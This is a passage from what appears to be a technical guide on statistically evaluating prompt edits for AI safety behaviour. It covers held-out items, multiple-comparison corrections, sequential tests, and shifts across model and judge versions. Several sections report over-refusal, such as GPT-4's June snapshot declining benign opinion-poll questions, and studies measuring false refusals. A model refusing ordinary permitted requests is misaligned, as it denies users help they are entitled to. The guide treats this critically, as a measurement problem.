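Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of facts copied from the training questions. The list didn't help even on those questions, where the prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on the test. It couldn't have raised the validation score either, since no validation task shared a topic with a training task. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the prompt on few tasks with a noisy judge, which is the most plausible explanation.

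Validation scores can even rise while scores on new tasks fall. In another version of the experiment, the optimizer received only a total score instead of comments on each aspect of a report. Over two runs, its prompts gained 0.040 on validation and lost 0.021 on 120 new tasks.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows that a small test set can fail to separate two drafts of a prompt. Ji used an optimizer to revise the prompts of three AI agents that debate whether evidence supports a claim. Two of the revised versions were each right on 16 of 24 development items, against 15 for the original. On 120 new items, one was right on 71 and the other on 61, a gap of more than 8 percentage points. The original was right on 64 of the new items, so a team that broke the tie with a coin toss would have had an even chance of choosing a version that did worse than the original.

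In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran an optimizer on benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, math and privacy. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on new test items. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, but test accuracy fell in three of those. The optimizer also had access to the validation items while revising prompts, so luck and edits too specific to those items could both have contributed to the gap between validation and test gains.

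Mitra and Mahmud also tried showing the optimizer the test items. Accuracy on those items was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they kept the items hidden. A team that edits its prompt after reading every failure in its suite is likewise measuring its pass rate on items it used to tune the prompt.

The largest reported drop is also the hardest to interpret. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) used GEPA to optimize prompts for math problems on 30 training examples and tested them on 50 others. Over five runs, the optimized prompts averaged 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the unedited prompt. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting to a narrow set of failures. However, the unedited prompt got only about 33% of the training problems right, so the training and test problems may have differed in difficulty or in how the program scored them. On a second benchmark of logic puzzles, the optimized and unedited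 prompts both averaged 79.2%.

### Cases with little or no gap

Revising a prompt on a small set doesn't always produce a gap between results on that set and results on new data. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, had three differently worded prompts extract the same information from hospital discharge notes. An automated procedure used 150 notes to revise one prompt and remove its systematic disagreements with the other two. Murin then tested all three prompts on another 150 notes, used only once. The median kappa between prompts was 0.70 on both sets.

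This is reassuring about that procedure, but it doesn't rule out overfitting elsewhere. Kappa here measures agreement among the prompts, which could all make the same mistake. The procedure also ran for only two rounds, on one prompt, and each note supplied 17 fields to compare. A team that picks the best of ten drafts using 40 pass/fail results is more likely to choose one that scored well by chance, because it is comparing more drafts on less data.

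There are also theoretical reasons why prompts may overfit less than their flexibility suggests. A generalization bound puts an upper limit on the error rate on new data, given the error rate on the training data. One standard form for a single prompt is:

new error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of examples and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. P is the probability a language model assigned to the prompt's exact wording before anyone looked at the examples. A short, natural prompt has a higher P, and so a smaller penalty, than a long list of special cases.

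*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applied a related bound to hate-speech classification with up to 160 examples. Its best result was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on new data. The bound guaranteed only that the error rate on new data was below 46.8%. A longer prompt, optimized purely for accuracy, had an error rate of 8.7% in training and 14.1% on new data. These modest gaps between training and new data suggest that simple prompts for simple tasks often perform about as well on new data. However, the guarantee is far too loose to justify approving a safety prompt.

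### Holding items back

The most direct remedy for lucky selection and narrow edits is to test the chosen prompt on items that played no part in writing or choosing it. A team can set up such a held-out set as follows:

1. **Group the items by failure type.** All wordings of one attack belong together. If nine paraphrases are in the development set and the tenth is in the held-out set, the tenth is hardly new.
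2. **Assign whole groups at random**, separately for harmful and benign requests.
3. **Give the held-out items to someone who isn't editing the prompt.** Reading the held-out failures and then rewording the prompt spoils the check, just as tuning a judge on its own validation labels does.
4. **Choose one draft on the development items**, and write down what result would justify releasing it.
5. **Run the old prompt and the chosen draft on the held-out items**, with no further edits afterward.

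Splitting by type is a demanding test, because there is no reason to expect an edit that stops one attack to stop unrelated ones. For a narrowly targeted fix, held-out items of other types mainly show whether the edit did damage. To check the fix itself, the team needs new requests of the same type from someone who hasn't seen the edit, plus similar-sounding benign requests.

Splitting a small suite leaves few items for either choosing a prompt or checking it. If the team in the example holds back ten harmful requests and six benign ones, it has 24 items left for choosing among drafts, the number on which Ji's two versions tied. Even if the new prompt refuses all ten held-out harmful requests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%. A team with 40 items would do better to keep them all for development and write new ones for the final check.

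Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A team could therefore use this check to detect a 20-point gain that was mostly luck, but not to tell whether a true gain was 3 points or 8. Lee and Kahng's participants had about eight items after ten minutes. At that pace, 64 items take about 80 minutes to write, and the team then has to grade 128 responses, one per item for each prompt.

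After the check, the new items can join the development suite, but the next final check needs another fresh set. Fresh items may improve the accuracy of the reported gain more than they improve the choice of prompt. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every round, doing so did not improve the final prompts.

### Correcting for the number of drafts

A team with no new items can still make its test stricter by correcting for the number of drafts it compares. If ten drafts are equally good and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which here is equivalent to requiring a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005. The Šidák correction gives a similar threshold of 0.0051.

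This makes a significant result impossible on the example suite. A mid-p value below 0.005 requires at least eight gains with no losses, but the old prompt fails only six items. With two or three drafts, six gains and no losses would be enough. A team that wants a significant improvement from this suite can therefore test at most three drafts, and one of them has to fix all six failures without causing new ones.

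Some methods lose less power:

- **Holm's method** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten drafts, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and it stops at the first one that isn't small enough. It is never stricter than Bonferroni.
- **Shaffer's method** is for comparing every pair of prompts. With three prompts, if A and B differ, at most one of the three pairs can still be equal. So once the smallest p-value is below 0.05/3, the other two need only be below 0.05.
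- **The Romano-Wolf method** resamples the items to estimate how large the biggest difference would be by chance. This allows for the correlation between prompts, which Bonferroni ignores. Arawjo recommends it only with 30 or more items.

Arawjo's eight prompts make 28 pairs to compare. With Bonett-Price intervals and a Šidák correction, 20 tickets were enough to rule out the worst prompt in 3% of draws. Eighty tickets were enough in 97% of draws, and could also rule out about two of the other prompts. Eighty tickets are two thirds of his collection, so the result would probably be less clear with 80 new ones. Comparing each draft only with the old prompt means fewer comparisons, which makes a real difference easier to detect.

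To test only the winner, a team can use White's Reality Check, which Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, applied to prompt optimization. The procedure is:

1. Measure each draft's gain over the old prompt.
2. Draw a new set of items from the suite, with replacement, and measure every draft's gain on it.
3. Subtract each draft's original gain, so that the resampled gains vary around zero.
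4. Record the largest of these centered gains.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the winner's original gain.

In one of their tests, 36 prompts classified 3,584 online comments as toxic or not. Each prompt's score was its accuracy on the identity group it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that luck alone would give the best of 36 on average. Scoring by the worst group roughly tripled the gain expected from luck, because each group contains only part of the data. A safety team does something similar if it ranks drafts by the category of attack they handle worst.

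Resampling is less reliable with 40 items, for the same reason that bootstrap intervals are, so a permutation test is a better choice. The team shuffles each item's results among the old prompt and all ten drafts, then finds the best gain in the shuffled data. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose best gain is at least as large as the best gain in the real data.

Any correction has to count every draft the team ran on the suite, including the discarded ones. Ji's best version fixed seven of the 120 new items and broke none, for a p-value of 0.0156. It was one of seven alternatives, so the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.11. When Ji tested the same version on another 120 items, it gained 5 points (p = 0.031). This result needs no correction because Ji had already chosen the version before the test. However, repeated runs of the original prompts also differed by about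 3 points.

### Limiting looks at the held-out set

A held-out set gradually becomes a development set if the team checks every draft against it. The simple corrections may also stop working, because they assume the list of drafts doesn't depend on earlier results. After ten rounds of detailed feedback, the tenth draft could fit the held-out items almost as closely as if its writer had read them.

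In 2015, Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, which limits what each check of a draft reveals about the held-out set. It compares the draft's scores on the development and held-out sets. If the scores are close, it reports only the development score, so the team learns almost nothing new about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the team reaches the limit, it needs a new held-out set.

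This works well with thousands of items, but not with 40. With 20 items in each half and a true pass rate of 85%, chance alone would give the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of 11 points. A threshold below that would use up the budget on noise, and a threshold well above it would miss most overfitting.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a minimum step, and otherwise repeats the old score. One version sets the step at one standard error of the paired difference. In the example that is 6.5 points, so the gain of 7.5 would count as a new best. But a draft that was only as good as the previous best would also exceed the step about one time in six. The Ladder's guarantee concerns the accuracy of the leading score, and the error bound shrinks only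 with the cube root of the number of items. For 40 items, 1/∛40 is 0.29, which is far too loose to be useful here.

A small team can use a stricter version of the same idea. Someone outside the editing team runs each finalist on the held-out set and reports only "accept" or "reject". Testing stops at the first "accept" or after five tries, each at a 1% significance level. Until a draft is accepted, the editors hear only "reject", so they learn nothing about individual items, and the total false-positive risk is at most 5%. However, they don't find out why a draft failed, and even with no losses, a draft needs seven gains to pass the mid-p test.

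### Testing in stages

Testing a single draft repeatedly as items are added also inflates false positives. If a team tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its false-positive rate is about 14%. A sequential test keeps the rate at 5%.

PACE, a test in Hu and Tang's comparison, works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and bets half the current balance that each discordant item will be a gain. A gain multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the prompts are equally good, gains and losses are equally likely, and the balance stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the team can accept the draft as soon as the balance reaches 20.

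The example's five gains and two losses would bring the stake to 1.5⁵ × 0.5², or 1.9. Reaching 20 takes at least eight gains, compared with five for a one-sided exact test with a fixed number of items. If gains and losses continued in the same ratio of five to two, the team would need about 190 items on average. But the team could stop much earlier if the new prompt turned out to be far better.

The 1-in-20 guarantee applies to one draft, chosen in advance and tested on fresh items. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the team first picks the best of several drafts or reuses the same items for later drafts. To test ten drafts, the team would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 200, and reaching 200 takes at least 14 gains.

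Stricter rules for choosing among prompts don't necessarily lead to better prompts. Over a series of rounds in Hu and Tang's experiments, none of the rules reliably beat keeping the highest scorer. A team can reasonably use the raw score to decide which draft to work on next, and save the strict test for deciding whether to release a draft.

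## When the model version changes

Every comparison so far assumes that both prompts run on the same model version. A pass rate depends on both the prompt and the model, so the 37 passes in the example describe the new wording only on the version tested. Another version might apply the same sentence more strictly, or might already refuse the requests the sentence was meant to stop.

*Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes moving an enterprise search product to newer models, quotes a warning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide that prompts written for other models may not work immediately. The guide explains that "existing instructions are followed more closely" and that the model infers fewer unstated rules. A line such as "be careful with medical questions" might make one version add a caution and the next refuse.

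### Fixed snapshots and moving names

A model snapshot is a fixed version of a model. Developers choose a model by name in each request, and some names always refer to one snapshot while others are updated to refer to newer ones. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each full Claude model ID refers to a single snapshot, including IDs without a date, such as claude-opus-4-7. But claude-sonnet-4-5, which looks much the same, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of an earlier model, so a team has to check the documentation to know which kind of name it is using.

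Google Cloud offers aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version of Gemini. OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four new snapshots under that alias from May to August 2026 and recommends a different model for products. A forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's original reason for offering fixed versions, which was that most metrics improve with a new release but some tasks may get worse.

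A model's behavior can change even when the snapshot is fixed. Anthropic keeps a model's weights constant but sometimes changes the software around it, including safety classifiers, which can cause minor differences in behavior. Behavior can also depend on how the model is accessed. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model refused in all 15 runs to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations, but the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time when accessed through the API, the interface that developers' programs use. A team should therefore test its prompt through the same route that its product uses.

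### Mistaking an update for a prompt effect

Suppose the team calls the model by a name that the provider can reassign to a new snapshot. The old prompt passes 34 items in June. The provider reassigns the name in July, and the new prompt passes 37 items in August. If the old prompt would also have passed 37 in August, changing the prompt did not raise the number of passes.

The team can't tell from the two sets of results whether the edit or the model update caused the difference, because each prompt ran on a different snapshot. A larger suite would make this worse, since the update's effect would become statistically significant and the team would credit it to the edit. Running both prompts on the same snapshot at the same time solves the problem and requires 40 extra responses. If the provider reports which snapshot produced each response, the team should save that as well.

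### The 2-by-2 design

When the prompt and the model both change, the team can run each prompt on each model. Here is an invented result for the 40-item suite:

| | Old prompt passes | New prompt passes | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 34 | 37 | +3 (5 gains, 2 losses) |
| New model | 36 | 35 | −1 (3 gains, 4 losses) |

A team that compared only the old prompt on the old model with the new prompt on the new model would see a gain of one item. That is the sum of a gain of two from the new model and a loss of one from the prompt edit. On these items, updating the model and keeping the old prompt would have been better.

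The prompt-model interaction is the effect of the edit on the new model minus its effect on the old one:

interaction = (35 − 36) − (37 − 34) = −4 items, or −10 points

An interaction of zero means that the edit changes the pass rate equally on both models. Its variance follows the same rule as any other difference:

Var(interaction) = Var(new-model effect) + Var(old-model effect) − 2 Cov(new-model effect, old-model effect)

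If the two effects are independent and equally noisy, the covariance is zero and the variance is twice that of a single paired comparison, so the standard error is about 1.41 times as large.

To calculate it from the results, the team takes each item's change on the new model and subtracts its change on the old one. If no item changes on both models, 14 items have a nonzero result, of which five are +1 and nine are −1:

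SE = √(14 − (−4)²/40)/40 = 9.2 points

The interaction has twice the variance of a single comparison on the old model, which has a standard error of 6.5 points. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from −28 to +8 points, and a coin-toss test on the 14 items gives an exact p-value of 0.42. The edit may work as well on the new model as on the old one.

The estimate is more precise when the same items improve on both models. If the three items that improved on the new model also improved on the old one, their gains cancel out and the standard error falls to 6.9 points. Without this overlap, the suite has 80% power only for interactions of about 26 points or more. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many items as detecting a prompt effect of the same size, and about eight times as many if the interaction is half the size of the prompt effect.

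Testing the edit separately on each model can't replace this calculation, because the edit can be significant on one model and not the other even when there is little evidence that its effect differs. Suppose it produces six gains and no losses on the old model (p = 0.03) and four gains and no losses on the new one (p = 0.125). If no item changed on both models, the exact p-value for the interaction is 0.75, so these results are little evidence that the edit works less well on the new model.

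A team about to release on the new model mostly needs the new model's row of the table. The interaction matters when the team wants to rely on evidence from the old model or use one prompt on several models. After its trouble with the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt, Anthropic now tests every change to that prompt on each model separately.

### The toxicity-detection case

In an early experiment of this kind, Ma and colleagues gave four prompts for detecting toxic text to five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. They tested on 1,000 online comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic.

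One of the updates was silent for anyone using the general name gpt-3.5-turbo. These are the accuracies on the online comments before and after it:

| Snapshot | Simple instruction | Instruction plus two examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 76.7% | 73.3% | −3.4 points |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 77.4% | +10.3 points |

The interaction is 13.7 points, and these two prompts switched rank. With 1,000 comments, chance in which items were chosen is unlikely to explain this. A third prompt, which described toxicity in detail, was the best of the four on the first four models but fell 8.7 points behind the prompt with examples on the newest model.

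Across all pairs of models, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these changes, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7, so most of them weren't run-to-run noise.

The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the online comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect a change in training method. Whatever the cause, a greater tendency to answer "non-toxic" would fit this pattern, because a model that always gave that answer would score 95.9% on the comments but only 57.5% on the discussions. Across all the updates, 90% of the GitHub answers that went from right to wrong were on toxic discussions.

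### The prime-number test

A shift in default answers caused a much more public misunderstanding in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test in the first version of the paper asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8% (Fortune, 2023).

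All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no factors below 30. The combined results indicated that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The reply concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but that the test gave no evidence of lost ability.

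The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June snapshot classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. The March score implies that the earlier snapshot got about 70% of the composites right, so it wasn't always answering "prime". This is probably because the set included easy composites, such as even numbers, which the reply had left out. The balanced test therefore shows a real drop in accuracy, but of 33 points instead of 95.

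The revised paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| Snapshot | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 points |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 points |

The June snapshot usually ignored the instruction and answered immediately. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The instruction lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points in March and raised it by 15.8 points in June.

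### Suites made only of harmful requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a suite made only of harmful requests, just as a model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on a test made only of primes. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. The share of 1,506 opinion-poll questions it answered also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%, so the apparent safety improvement may only reflect a greater tendency to refuse in the June snapshot.

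To separate the two explanations, Gupta and Tanwisuth use two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of benign ones. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share below it:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. Suppose the team keeps its old prompt and changes only the model:

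| | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Total passes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 of 25 | 1 of 15 | 34 | 2.34 | 0.33 |
| New model | 24 of 25 | 4 of 15 | 35 | 2.37 | −0.56 |

On the harmful items alone, the refusal rate rises from 80% to 96%. With the benign items included, d′ is almost unchanged, and the main difference is that the new model refuses more often. Both measures are rough estimates with so few items, but the benign items are needed to see the shift.

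### How well prompt effects carry over

The best evidence on refusals compares different models rather than successive versions of one. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models, and all of them refused more readily under prompts that stress refusal (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that stress answering (0.55). The effect on d′ differed in direction from model to model. A team can therefore expect a stricter prompt to stay stricter on a new model, but it has less reason to expect any gain in d′ to carry over.

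The size of an instruction's effect can still vary between models. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), the same standing instructions had the most influence on Gemma and almost none on GLM. Switching models changed compliance with the instructions by 2.5 points for one pair and 3.3 for another.

Refusal rates can also change between versions under the same prompt. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found them more stable within model families than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, over-refusal on one benchmark rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models and more in a newer Qwen model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which asked models to adopt personas, found that false refusals nearly disappeared in newer Llama and Qwen models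 but increased in Gemma 2. A team therefore can't assume that refusal rates will be stable across versions of the model it uses.

There is more evidence on tasks other than refusal, and it is mixed:

- **Chess puzzles.** *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimized prompts between models in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five of the seven others worse.
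- **Logical inference.** In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimized for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on 400 items. About one answer in ten changed. At that rate, 400 items can reliably detect a change of only about 4 points for a single pair of models.
- **A forced migration.** *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) moved a prompt from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better prompt than the original. Some rewrites reduced errors on the main test by making the model say "I don't know" more often, but lowered accuracy on another test.
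- **An upgrade.** According to *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts optimized on GPT-3.5 Turbo still beat default prompts by 1.3% to 3.3% on GPT-4o. Further optimization on the new model often eroded that advantage by overwriting useful instructions.

Prompt rankings carry over between models less well than these average effects might suggest. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which different models' prompt rankings agreed at only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It also cites evidence that the best prompt templates don't transfer reliably even within a model family. Model rankings also depend on the prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found only a weak correlation between model rankings with default prompts and those with optimized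 prompts.

On some tasks, the choice of model matters far more than the wording of the prompt. Murin also ran the three hospital-note prompts on the same 1,500 notes with two dated OpenAI snapshots, one of a small model and one of a full-size model. Switching models changed the reported main reason for admission on nearly half of the notes, while switching prompts changed it on about one in eight. The two snapshots differ in size as well as version, so a routine update would probably change fewer answers.

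### When the judge changes

A new judge can change the pass rate even if the assistant's responses stay the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two judging prompts fixed and changed the model behind them. The judges graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and human grades served as the correct answers.

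Newer versions weren't consistently better. With the simpler prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini turned 28.0% of all grades from right to wrong. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash did this to only 2.3%. Three repeated runs of the Gemini judges gave almost identical accuracy, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the differences between them. Pass/fail grades would probably change less often than grades on a four-point scale. Even so, Yu and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels after every model update.

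If the team has saved its responses, it can separate the judge's effect from the prompt's without running the assistant again. It grades both prompts' responses with both judges, which is another 2-by-2 design:

| | Old prompt's responses | New prompt's responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 34 pass | 35 pass | +1 |
| New judge | 36 pass | 37 pass | +1 |

Comparing the old judge's 34 with the new judge's 37 would suggest a gain of three passes, but two of those come from the change of judge. Here the difference between the prompts is the same under both judges. If it weren't, people would have to label the responses before the team could trust either result. If the old judge is no longer available, the team should at least regrade both sets of responses with the new one.

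### Reusing an old baseline

Whether the old prompt's earlier results are still usable depends on what has changed since the team collected them:

| Change since the baseline | What to do |
|---|---|
| None, and the snapshot is fixed | Reuse it to screen drafts, but rerun it before a release decision |
| The model snapshot, or a name that may have moved | Rerun the old prompt on every item |
| Temperature, tools or the route to the model | Rerun the old prompt on every item |
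| The judge or a pass rule | Regrade the stored responses under both prompts |
| New items only | Run the old prompt on the new items |

The rerun before release guards against changes in the provider's software and in server conditions, and gives the team a rough check on the baseline. In the earlier case with ten unstable items, two runs of the same prompt rarely differ on seven or more items, so a difference that large probably reflects a real change rather than ordinary run-to-run noise. A smaller difference doesn't rule out an update, because one that permanently changed the results on two items could easily go unnoticed.

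Providers also eventually retire fixed snapshots. For example, OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027. Before a shutdown, the team should run both prompts on the old snapshot several times and save every response, along with the exact prompt, settings and model name. It can regrade those responses later but can't run new items after the shutdown.
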